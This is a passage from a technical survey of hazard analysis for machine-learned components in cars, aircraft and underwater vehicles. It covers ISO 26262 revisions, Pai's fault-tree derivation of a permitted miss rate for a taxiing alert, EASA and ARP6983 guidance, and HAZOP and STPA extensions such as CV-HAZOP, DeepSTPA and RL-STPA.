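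This loop connects the component to the vehicle, but only by trial and correction, and the paper does not work through a case. Its figures show how much the loop would have to achieve. At 100 kilometres per hour, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. To meet the target, at most one in a thousand of these could lead to an undesired event. Confirming the target directly with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 million kilometres without an event. The objection therefore still holds for Level 3 systems, though aviation engineers have used a fault tree to derive a required error rate for a simpler function.

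### Rating the weaknesses of neural networks

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, started from the technology instead of a vehicle function. They considered five known weaknesses of neural networks in perception: poor generalisation to new conditions, high computing requirements, lack of explainability, implausible outputs such as floating pedestrians, and lack of robustness to disturbed inputs. They rated each weakness using both the ISO 26262 hazard analysis and the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard.

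The double rating is useful because the same weakness can cause harm by accident or be exploited in an attack. A network that is sensitive to small changes in its input may miss a car by accident, or because someone has put a sticker on the car that makes the network classify the road as empty. In the threat analysis, poor generalisation and lack of robustness received high risk levels, and implausible outputs received a medium one.

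The ratings are weak evidence. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based them on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. Several entries are causes of hazards rather than hazards. "Inability to validate or debug model", for example, describes a problem for developers, not a state of the vehicle. Severity and exposure also depend on the particular situation. Poor generalisation can lead to a harmless stop in one place and a fatal collision in another.

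Pavlitska and colleagues also checked nine standards and laws for coverage of the five weaknesses. They mark only UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, as covering all five, and they give ISO 26262 no marks. UL 4600 directly names problems of neural networks, including deliberate attacks and unpredictable outputs, and requires makers to justify their safety claims rigorously.

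### Revisions under way

A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. The testing company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that it would not appear before 2027. According to UL, the plans include adapting the software part to machine learning, adding guidance on training data, and aligning the standard with ISO/PAS 8800 and with ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving.

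The parts of the new edition are at different stages. Work on Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, began on 21 October 2024, according to the project notice, ISO's *Road vehicles*, and the part is to be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". ISO lists the comment period on a working draft of Part 1, the vocabulary that defines hazard, as closed on 3 March 2026. The hardware part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, is further ahead, as a draft international standard dated 14 October 2026. The 2018 texts remain in force until the new edition replaces them, alongside ISO 21448 from 2022 and the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800. The draft vocabulary exempts systems already in production or under development when the new edition appears, so many cars will reach the road under the older rules.

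## An aircraft braking alert: from a fault tree to a required error rate

A hazard analysis under ISO 26262 gives carmakers an integrity level but no error rate for the trained component. Aircraft engineers get a level and also a maximum failure probability, because aviation authorities publish one for each class of failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives from such a probability the share of camera images in which a neural network may miss a sign. The example is an aircraft emergency braking system with a camera that looks for No Entry signs, which mark restricted parts of an airport. Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, analyses the alert that warns a crew taxiing towards one of these signs.

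### Severity sets both a probability and a level

SAE International, an engineering standards body, describes the assessment process for civil aircraft in ARP4761A, last revised in December 2023. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) outlines the stages of this process. In the functional hazard assessment, analysts review what the aircraft has to do, identify the ways each function could fail and classify the severity. In the preliminary safety assessment, they examine a proposed architecture, derive safety requirements and give each part an assurance level. In the final assessment, they examine the system as built.

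Analysts call each entry in a functional hazard assessment a failure condition. Pai treats the term as aviation's word for hazard, although a failure condition starts from a failed function rather than a dangerous state, such as an aircraft being on the wrong taxiway. Pai counts errors in the requirements among the causes of failure conditions, so an aviation analyst can record as a cause an omission like Uber's failure to account for jaywalkers.

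Each severity class has a maximum average probability and a development assurance level. For large passenger aircraft, the customary values are:

| Severity of the failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A |

A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins, slightly increases the crew's workload or causes passengers physical discomfort. Failures with no safety effect get level E.

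Hardware has to meet both the probability and the level. Ordinary software has to meet only the level, which determines how rigorously its developers must work. As Pai explains, the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a disciplined process to find and correct errors. This practice assumes that work at the assigned level gives enough confidence that no design error in the software will contribute to a hazard, according to AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), written by a team from Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other members of an aerospace research group.

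AVSI considers the assumption arguably justified for conventional code but not for neural networks, which lack an adequate specification. Losing confidence in the software also weakens a common safeguard in aircraft design, running the same software on several independent computers in case one breaks down. AVSI adds that testing alone cannot practically provide the confidence that safety-critical applications need. That objection is strongest for catastrophic failures, which are limited to one in a billion hours, and much weaker for an alert that may fail once in a thousand.

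### A corrected fault tree

Pai adapts a braking system that Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues analysed in 2024. They rated a failure of the alert as minor. Pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs and slowing down, and the alert is extra protection in case the crew is distracted. The system can also apply the brakes itself, but Pai leaves that function out.

The camera sends images to a neural network, which classifies each one as containing a No Entry sign or not. A simple counting rule then confirms or rejects the sign. The braking controller passes a confirmed sign to the flight warning system, which alerts the crew.

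Pai found an error in how the 2024 fault tree handled missing alerts. Dmitriev and colleagues had listed an alert given without cause as a malfunction, but had equated a missing alert with loss of the alert function. An alert can be missing even when the braking and warning systems are both operating. This matters to a designer because a self-test that detects a failed system would not detect a working one that has missed a sign. Pai therefore divides the malfunction into an unnecessary alert and a missing one.

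Pai also moves the counting rule, which the 2024 design called tracking, from the braking controller to the learned component. He treats the rule as inseparable from that component, so the component's target applies to confirmed signs, not single images. He follows normal practice in omitting logic errors in the controller and the warning system from the fault tree, but departs from that practice by including the learned component's wrong outputs as a basic event with a probability.

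The rest of the allocation comes from the 2024 analysis, which allows the alert to malfunction with a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. The limit for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, which is a tenth of the alert's total if an average flight lasts four hours. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000. He states this limit per taxi operation, which is consistent with an aircraft passing one sign while taxiing out and one while taxiing in.

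### Six detections out of twelve

The component has twelve images in which to find the sign. Pai takes that number from the 2024 study, and the distances roughly account for it. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, a pilot who needs 3 seconds to react covers 46 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared adds v²/2a = 238/12, or 20 metres. The network must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection.

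The counting rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. Seven or more misses therefore mean no alert. If every image has the same probability *p* of a miss and the misses are independent, the probability of failing to confirm the sign is a binomial sum:

P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose the *i* missed images. The sum reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at a miss rate of no more than 0.1 in testing. At that rate the first term is 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.59, and the whole sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The component would then miss about one sign in 20,000, provided the network's misses are independent.

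The allowable miss rate depends on the chosen threshold of six detections. By the same calculation, requiring only five detections would allow a miss rate of about 0.17, and requiring seven would allow about 0.08. A lower threshold makes the requirement on the network easier to meet, but it also means that fewer false detections are enough to trigger an alert. Pai assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign, and he acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes his requirements too optimistic.

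Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution instead and got a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of five. Pai calls the justification for those choices weak. With those two values, the binomial sum gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit, which supports his criticism.

Testers then need enough images to measure the miss rate. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance δ that an error rate measured on *n* independent samples differs from the true rate by more than a tolerance ε:

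δ = 2e^(−2nε²), so n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

He sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. This gives 7.6/0.000288, or at least 26,393 samples. Halving ε would quadruple the number of samples. The estimate is cautious because the inequality holds for any distribution of errors, and Pai expects that other methods could reduce it.

One of Pai's further requirements needs rewording. It caps the share of misses in a set of twelve images at 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. If the cap applies to every set, it allows only two misses per set, while the counting rule allows six. A network with exactly a 10 percent chance of missing each image, independently of the others, would meet the main requirement but exceed the cap in about 11 percent of sets.

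### When one cause spoils all twelve images

The twelve images show the same sign, in the same light, within little more than a second. If glare or faded paint hides the sign in the first image, it will probably hide it in the next eleven. The required miss rate of 0.1 then says little about how often the component overlooks a sign, as three invented networks show:

| How the misses occur | Average miss rate per image | Probability of not confirming a sign | Relative to the limit |
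|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.100 | 0.00005 | One quarter |
| Independently in 9.5% of images for most signs, but in every image for 5 signs in 1,000 | 0.0995 | 0.005 | 25 times |
| In all twelve images or in none | 0.100 | 0.1 | 500 times |

All three networks meet the per-image requirement. The second is the most worrying, because a tester who looks only at the average would judge it slightly better than the first.

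Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated and that his formula's independence condition is not met. He defends the formula by saying that he uses it to set requirements, not to verify them. Testers must check the network on realistic, correlated data against all ten of his requirements. One of these is the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a whole sign, and a large enough test would show that the second and third networks exceed it.

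He also makes a stronger claim, that any network verified against his figures will meet the limit. He reasons that random misses lie between perfect performance and consistent failure, so his figures are the tolerable worst case. The claim is false for the per-image figure, because the third network meets it and still fails 500 times too often. The claim is true if testers also verify the limit for whole signs, but then the per-image rate is only a design target and not part of the proof.

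For this alert, testing whole signs may be practical. About 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure would support the limit with 95 percent confidence, and about 34,500 would support it with 99.9 percent confidence. Pai's 26,393 samples must also be independent, and images from the same approach are not. Testers therefore could not take twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches. They would need closer to 26,393 separate approaches, spread over many signs, airports and weather conditions. Testing whole signs would thus take similar effort, and it needs no assumption about how the images are related.

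If analysts rated the alert as major and divided the budget in the same way, the limit per sign would fall a hundredfold to 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the miss rate allowed by the binomial sum would only halve, to about 0.06. Testing the limit directly at 95 percent confidence would require 1.5 million approaches without a failure. Engineers would therefore have a strong incentive to rely on the formula, even though a mistake about independence would have more serious consequences for an alert rated major.

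### Whether a fixed model can have a failure probability

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rejects this use of fault trees. Like Leveson and Thomas, Khlaaf starts from the point that software does not fail at random. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. In Khlaaf's view, measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the design faults behind the failures. The objection applies more strongly to machine-learned models because they are larger and harder to predict. Khlaaf prefers system-level methods modelled on the American military standard.

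Pai agrees that a fixed network's errors are systematic. The randomness comes from the images, because some conditions occur more often than others. He defines the probability of failure as the total probability of all inputs on which the model is wrong:

P(failure) = Σ 1(model is wrong on x) × P(x), over all inputs x

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the model is wrong on input *x* and 0 if it is right. Suppose a network misses every sign with a low sun behind it and detects all others. If a low sun is behind the sign in 4 percent of images, the miss rate is 4 percent, even though the network is deterministic. Pai also proves that, for a yes-or-no classifier, this probability equals the generalisation error, the usual machine-learning measure of performance on new data.

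The definition addresses Khlaaf's point about feasibility only when the set of operating conditions is known and stable. At an airport where the sun is behind the sign in 20 percent of images, the same network would miss twice as many signs as Pai's requirement allows. Pai recognises this risk of distribution shift and relies on a careful description of the operational design domain to limit it.

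Such descriptions are hard to write. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2026) point out that engineers can often give the range of each condition, but that it may be almost impossible to define in advance how conditions combine, particularly when this depends on the weather. They instead build the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition becomes the centre of a region, and a new condition belongs to the domain if it is close enough to the recorded ones. They tried the method on artificial data and on a real aviation case. It could help a monitor recognise unfamiliar conditions, but it does not supply the probabilities in Pai's formula, because the number of times a condition was recorded does not affect the shape of the domain.

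Khlaaf's other point, about finding design faults, still applies. Pai's fault tree ends at "failure to confirm detection", with no branches for sun, paint or snow. Engineers can learn from it how often the network may miss a sign, but they need another method to search for the causes. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* proposes using language models to draft hazard scenarios from aviation incident reports. Qualified analysts would review the drafts before entering any in the hazard log, and the drafts would not count towards certification.

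### EASA asks for a conservative estimate

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, takes a position close to Pai's in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It asks applicants for a safety assessment of every AI-based system and keeps the existing process as far as possible. The acceptable risk is no higher than for an equivalent traditional system. Applicants add several steps for the learned component:

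- list its failure modes and the means of detecting them;
- choose performance metrics that give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode, where the assessment has to be quantitative;
- add margins for the difference between performance on known data and performance on new data;
- detect inputs from outside the operational design domain and keep the aircraft safe when they occur;
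- identify sources of uncertainty and separate those that more data could reduce from those that it could not.

EASA's worked outline uses much the same steps as Pai's derivation. Applicants translate a performance metric into a failure probability, add a margin and calculate how later processing, such as a counting rule, changes the result. They also look for parts of the operational design domain where errors cluster, and limit or redesign the system there. That step could detect the problem with the second network in the table above, which fails on a small group of signs.

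EASA warns in its paper that the error measures are averages, and in a footnote it calls the link between probability in machine learning and safety analysis challenging and in need of further investigation. Where designers duplicate a function, EASA suggests checking that the copies' errors are uncorrelated. It gives this advice for separate units, but successive images from one camera need the same check.

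The assessment continues after approval. Applicants decide in advance which data to record in service and which thresholds would show that a design assumption, including any about operating conditions, no longer holds. For Pai's network, this would mean monitoring changes in the mix of signs, airports and lighting.

For now, EASA limits how much can depend on a learned component. On an aircraft, the component may not contain any part at level A or B, and applicants may not use the system's architecture to justify a lower level for parts inside the component. Pai's alert would be within the limit, at level D, because its failure would be minor.

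### A joint standard still in draft

SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, have worked since 2019 on a detailed standard for learned components, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their 2025 presentation to American regulators, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describes Draft 7. The standard's first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. It excludes information security and human factors.

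Developers still have to carry out the ordinary functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above level C. The draft sets the same limit as EASA for aircraft, but for air traffic systems on the ground it goes one level higher, allowing software assurance level 2, which EASA's 2024 paper excludes.

In their draft, SAE International and EUROCAE follow the software tradition on failure probability. They treat a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and the acceptance of some error. These two statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its performance requirement. A network that misses one image in ten could then count as correct, but someone would still have to derive that permitted error rate.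 Pai reports that parts of his work have informed the committee.

*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), on computer hardware for neural networks in aircraft, expects EASA to recognise the standard as a means of complying with its future rules. Those rules are at the proposal stage as well:

| Document | Latest steps | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance |
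| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments due by 12 August 2026 | Draft guidance |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025 | Proposed specifications |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | First SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments; publication planned for June 2026 | In development as of June 2026 |

The 2025 notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026, but EASA (2026) listed only the first in a September summary for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. In that summary, EASA also calls for a clear link between evidence about an AI system and the aviation safety assessment, but doesn't prescribe a calculation. Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to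 reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Pai's argument that pilots remain the main safeguard would not apply to many such systems, so analysts would have to rate the same missed sign more severely.

EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued in June 2026, still includes the joint standard, ED-324, among the standards in development, so the standard missed its planned date or came very close to doing so. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target for a supporting-information document and a study of what reinforcement learning would add.

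## An underwater vehicle and a learned braking controller: extending the analysis into training

Many of the causes missing from Pai's fault tree lie in how developers collected the images, labelled them and trained the network. Several research groups have adapted HAZOP and STPA to cover this development work as well as the finished machine.

### Guide words at three levels

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP for a small underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer into it. The vehicle's camera sends images to YOLO, a widely used neural network that identifies and locates objects in view. The path planner uses YOLO's output to steer the vehicle.

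An ordinary HAZOP of this vehicle can name "misclassification" as the cause of a collision. It cannot go much further, because the team works from a diagram of the running system, which has no box for labelling or training. Qi and colleagues therefore repeat the HAZOP at three levels, each divided into nodes, the functions that the team examines one by one:

- **System:** the user, the hardware and data transmission.
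- **Machine-learning lifecycle:** data collection, labelling, preprocessing, training settings, deployment and localisation (working out where the vehicle is).
- **Inside the network:** feature extraction and object detection. In a network of up to five layers, each layer can be a separate node. In larger networks, analysts group the layers into blocks.

Some of the old guide words needed new meanings. In a chemical plant "less" can mean too little water, while in the lifecycle it means too little data. "Part of" now means an incomplete definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also add five guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label part of the data). These rows come from their analysis:

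| Level | Node | Deviation | Result | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data flow from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic trajectory | Sensor briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| Lifecycle | Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | People make mistakes | Check the labels |
| Lifecycle | Data collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | Contaminated input data | Trace where the data came from |
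| Lifecycle | Localisation | No localisation | Vehicle loses its estimated position | Sensor breakdown | Map and plan the route in advance |
| Inside the network | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Loss of image information | Unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses the image | Choose a suitable type of pooling |

Qi and colleagues call a problem at the two lower levels a latent hazard because it cannot lead directly to an accident. Most latent hazards are causes in the STPA handbook's terminology.

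The team connects the levels by looking for shared guide words. "No localisation" and "no action" both contain "no", so the team asks whether one causes the other. Here, "no localisation" probably causes "no action", because if the sensors break down, the vehicle loses its estimated position and the planner can't use it to steer. A vehicle that takes no action drifts with the current, which produces the erratic trajectory in the first row.

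The rule works less well for training errors. "Wrong label" shares its guide word with the system-level "wrong value", but the published rows for "wrong value" describe faulty hardware and conflicting information that lead to a loss of communication, whereas a wrong label leads to a misclassified object. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective and that their rule works only if experts use the same ones. They also say that the higher-level deviation causes the lower-level problem, but in their own examples bad training data causes the vehicle's problems. A second proposal links the levels by probabilities in a Bayesian network, but its numbers are only illustrative.

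One mitigation in the lifecycle table is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above "X", but the table gives no value for X. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, show how engineers could derive one for a similar vehicle that inspects underwater pipelines and cables. In one of their HAZOP rows, the detector misclassifies an object and passes a "wrong value" to the path planner, and the vehicle comes too close to a pipeline. They turn such rows into chains of events and join the chains into a fault tree. Engineers can then work back from a tolerable probability for the top event to a permitted misclassification rate.

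Dong and colleagues suggest basing the tolerable probability on the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but they warn that there may not be enough data on it. They could estimate how often the network misclassifies images from a simulated water tank, weighting each kind of image by how often it occurs, as Pai does, but without a target they could not say whether the result was good enough.

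### Four modes and 947 entries

A HAZOP row starts from a deviation, so it can overlook outputs that do not deviate from anything. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, sort a component's hazardous outputs into four modes, based on whether the output is accurate and whether developers would have expected it from their validation tests.

| Mode | Example |
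|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly measures the distance to a lane marking that road workers have removed but that is still visible |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone trained by trial and error banks left to avoid an oncoming aircraft, the best action under its scoring rule, but the rules of the air require both to bank right |
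| Unexpected with error | A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

The two accurate modes are the main contribution. A maximum error rate like the one Pai later derived for the braking alert does not protect against them, because a tester would mark these outputs as correct. But whether an output counts as accurate depends on the test labels. If the labels excluded removed lane markings, the first example would count as an error.

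Smith and colleagues describe the modes as a guide to thinking, not a complete list, and intend them for use alongside FMEA. An analyst takes each output of the component and asks how it could contribute to a hazard in each mode. Smith and colleagues also provide a template for the safety argument that should follow. For the expected and accurate mode, developers have to argue that the output is either harmless or blocked when it crosses a safety threshold, and that they have dealt with the known causes.

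*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) is at the other extreme, with a list of 947 entries. It applies HAZOP to computer vision in general. The team followed information from the light source through the air and the objects in view to the camera and the algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations with 52 parameters, such as an object's texture or the camera's exposure time. Pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gave 884 combinations, some with several meanings and some with none. According to a summary by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine vision experts a year.

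"No" applied to "texture", for example, means a surface without any pattern. Stereo vision measures distance by finding the same point in the images from two cameras, so a blank wall is a problem because it has no points to match.

Zendel and colleagues used the list to check test data. Six experts went through the entries for stereo vision and judged 289 relevant and 552 not applicable. They could not decide on the other 106 from the test data alone. They then searched three public datasets for the 289 relevant hazards:

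| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

An algorithm could therefore do well on any of these datasets without being tested on most of the listed conditions. Each missing condition also describes a test image that someone could create.

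Zendel and colleagues then tested whether the algorithms made more errors at the hazards. Experts outlined the hazards in the images, and six stereo algorithms processed the images. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image. Boxes of the same size placed at random had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the result. The KITTI results are less reliable because correct distances were available for fewer than half of the pixels.

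This is evidence from outside the worksheet that entries on the list correspond to real difficulties. It doesn't show how many difficulties the list omits, or whether experts without the list would have outlined the same areas. All six algorithms were also hand-designed, not trained. CV-HAZOP covers what can go wrong between the scene and the algorithm's output, but it has no location for labelling or training, which the hierarchical HAZOP covers.

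### Developers as controllers

Three of the researchers who developed the hierarchical HAZOP also worked on a similar extension of STPA. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) began *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* with a survey. They found 144 papers through a keyword search and kept the 31 that substantively combined STPA with learned or autonomous systems. Autonomous road vehicles were the most common subject. Seventeen of the 31 papers modified STPA, often by combining it with another technique such as fault trees. All 31 produced safety requirements, and four also produced test cases.

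Only two of the 31 papers modelled the development of the system as well as its operation, and none examined the inside of a learned component. The search terms also covered robots and autonomous systems in general, and the list includes a smart television, so there may be less evidence on trained models than a total of 31 papers suggests. Still, the survey supports the claim that analysts had mostly left training out when they applied STPA to learned systems.

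DeepSTPA extends STPA by enlarging the control structure while keeping the usual steps. It treats developers as controllers, and their decisions during data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment as control actions that can be unsafe. A second set of loops shows how data passes through the layers of the network.

Qi and colleagues demonstrate DeepSTPA on an emergency braking system that learned by trial and error. In this kind of training, a reward function scores each action in a simulation, and the network learns to estimate which action will earn the highest total. The stage of data preparation becomes "environment preparation", in which a developer designs the reward function and the simulated scenarios. The first unsafe control action, UCA-1, is an incomplete reward function, which can lead to a collision as follows:

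| Stage | Control action | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Environment preparation | Developer supplies the reward function | UCA-1: a secondary goal is missing |
| Training | Training process adjusts the network to earn more reward | Network learns to ignore the missing goal |
| Evaluation | Developer approves the network after tests | Tests do not reveal the omission |
| Operation | Network sends signals to the brakes | UCA-3: the correct signal does not arrive |
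| Mishap | – | Car hits something; damage or injury |

Qi and colleagues do not say which goal is missing. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward function penalises collisions and early braking but does not reward keeping a margin, and that every simulated road is dry. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and decelerating at 8 metres per second squared needs v²/2a = 100/16, or 6.25 metres, to stop. The network can earn the maximum reward by braking 7 metres from an obstacle. On a wet road with half the deceleration, the car would hit the obstacle at √(100 − 2 × 4 × 7), or about 6.6 metres per second.

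The hazard here, as with the warehouse truck, is that the car is closer to the obstacle than its stopping distance. Qi and colleagues list mishaps but no hazards of this kind, so their record omits the condition designers must prevent.

They also trace UCA-3 into the network. In UCA-4, a layer that scans the image uses too large a window or step and passes on too little information. In UCA-5, the network's estimate of the reward for an action differs from the true value. They suggest four remedies for UCA-5, but none has a criterion that a tester could check. One of them, "experience replay", reuses stored experiences during training, but their description of the training stage already includes a store for this purpose.

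### What a longer list proves

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than plain STPA for learned systems. Their comparison rates the two methods on six attributes:

| Attribute | STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | Partial | Comprehensive |
| Causes identified | Partial | Comprehensive |
| Types of cause | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, learned model |
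| Phases covered | Operation | Development and operation |
| Time and cost | Low | High |
| Complexity | Low | High |

A reader can verify only the third and fourth rows from the method itself. The other ratings are the judgement of DeepSTPA's designers, who report neither the number of hazards found nor the hours spent. For plain STPA, they used another team's published analysis of an emergency braking system with sensors, a controller and actuators. They applied DeepSTPA to a learned system from a different source, so differences between the two systems or teams could account for part of the result.

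They call the result unsurprising, because a method that models more control actions will yield more unsafe ones. That is true, but it means the comparison could hardly have come out differently. Each developer decision added to the model is checked for four types of unsafe action, so ten more decisions add 40 prompts, whether or not any of them leads to a new hazard.

The number of unsafe control actions also depends on how analysts classify each entry. Qi and colleagues' UCA-2, "Wrong hyperparameter setting", lacks the context that STPA requires. UCA-4 and UCA-5 explain why UCA-3 happens, so an analyst using plain STPA could record both as loss scenarios under UCA-3. DeepSTPA would then list more unsafe control actions than plain STPA but contain the same information.

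Many of the added entries would also fit any project. An analyst at Uber could have written "incomplete list of goals" before the Tempe crash without thinking of pedestrians who cross between crosswalks. Merely adding "check the list for completeness" would have lengthened the record without filling that gap.

The argument for looking at development is still sound. A reward function or a labelling rule is a decision that someone can review before training, when it is easy to correct, and an analysis of the running car has no place to record it. To find out whether DeepSTPA finds such problems more reliably than a competent team with plain STPA, independent analysts would have to apply both methods to the same system, and someone would have to check the additional entries against failures in testing or service. CV-HAZOP did part of this by measuring error rates. In *Beyond the ML Model*, a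 2023 study of text-to-image software, the same people applied two established methods to the same development process.

The extra work also matters, since plain STPA may already be too slow for many developers. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that researchers found STPA potentially useful but too time-consuming for rapid development, and that developers often lack the expertise for it. The paper proposes using language models to support them.

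### Work since 2023

The CV-HAZOP list has continued to grow and had more than 1,000 entries by the time of Zendel's doctoral dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (2023). Earlier, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) applied a tailored version of the list to five stereo datasets and found that images with hazards tended to be the difficult ones for nine algorithms. Researchers have also adapted guide words for robots. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) redefines the guide words of SHARD, a relative of HAZOP that follows the flow of information, and warns that the results depend on how creatively analysts apply them.

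*From Silos to Systems* (2024) also extends STPA, and points out that the results can differ drastically depending on whether the chosen scope is the training data, the model or the people involved. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) extends the method to general-purpose models.

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, deal with systems that change themselves in service. A car might retune its own brake controller, for example, and choose settings that are wrong for the road. They treat the part that makes such changes as a controller with its own unsafe control actions, and sort the changes into four types:

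- **Type 0:** the change does not affect any safety function.
- **Type I:** the system chooses from options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions.
- **Type II:** the options are safe only in certain conditions, which the system has to check first.
- **Type III:** engineers cannot show in advance that the options are safe, so the system has to assess each one while running.

A network that retrained itself in service would normally be Type III, the hardest to justify. Diemert and Weber applied their method to three systems from the literature and found it workable, but this does not show that the method finds more than plain STPA would.

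The closest successor to DeepSTPA also deals with learning by trial and error. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, analyse a simulated delivery drone whose network learned to fly the whole mission. Because nobody can divide the network into separate controllers, they divide the mission instead, into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then look for loss scenarios by experiment, disturbing the drone in each phase to see what goes wrong. For obstacle avoidance, they varied the wind:

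| Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Unlike DeepSTPA, this lets a reviewer see how often an unsafe action leads to failure and under what conditions. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, provided the obstacles resemble those in training.

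Their own hazard list contradicts this conclusion. Hazard H-1 is the drone violating its minimum separation of 0.25 metres from obstacles, which it did in still air while completing every flight. The success rate measures only completed missions. The sample is also small, so 20 flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

The last step in RL-STPA uses the findings to revise training. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they have not yet published results for the retrained drone. They acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases and that a simulation may not reproduce every real condition. They cite DeepSTPA but do not compare it with RL-STPA.

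## Navy weapons software: control categories and hazards in the data

Unlike Pai, who gave a neural network a permitted failure rate, American weapons engineers assess software without one. In MIL-STD-882E, the military standard that also defines the hazard log, the Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. Developers generally write such software for one application, so engineers have no past data for estimating a rate. Instead, they consider how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has over the hazardous equipment.

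### From control to workload

The standard has five control categories. Combining the category with the severity gives a software criticality index, in which 1 is the most demanding:

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls the equipment; nothing else can step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
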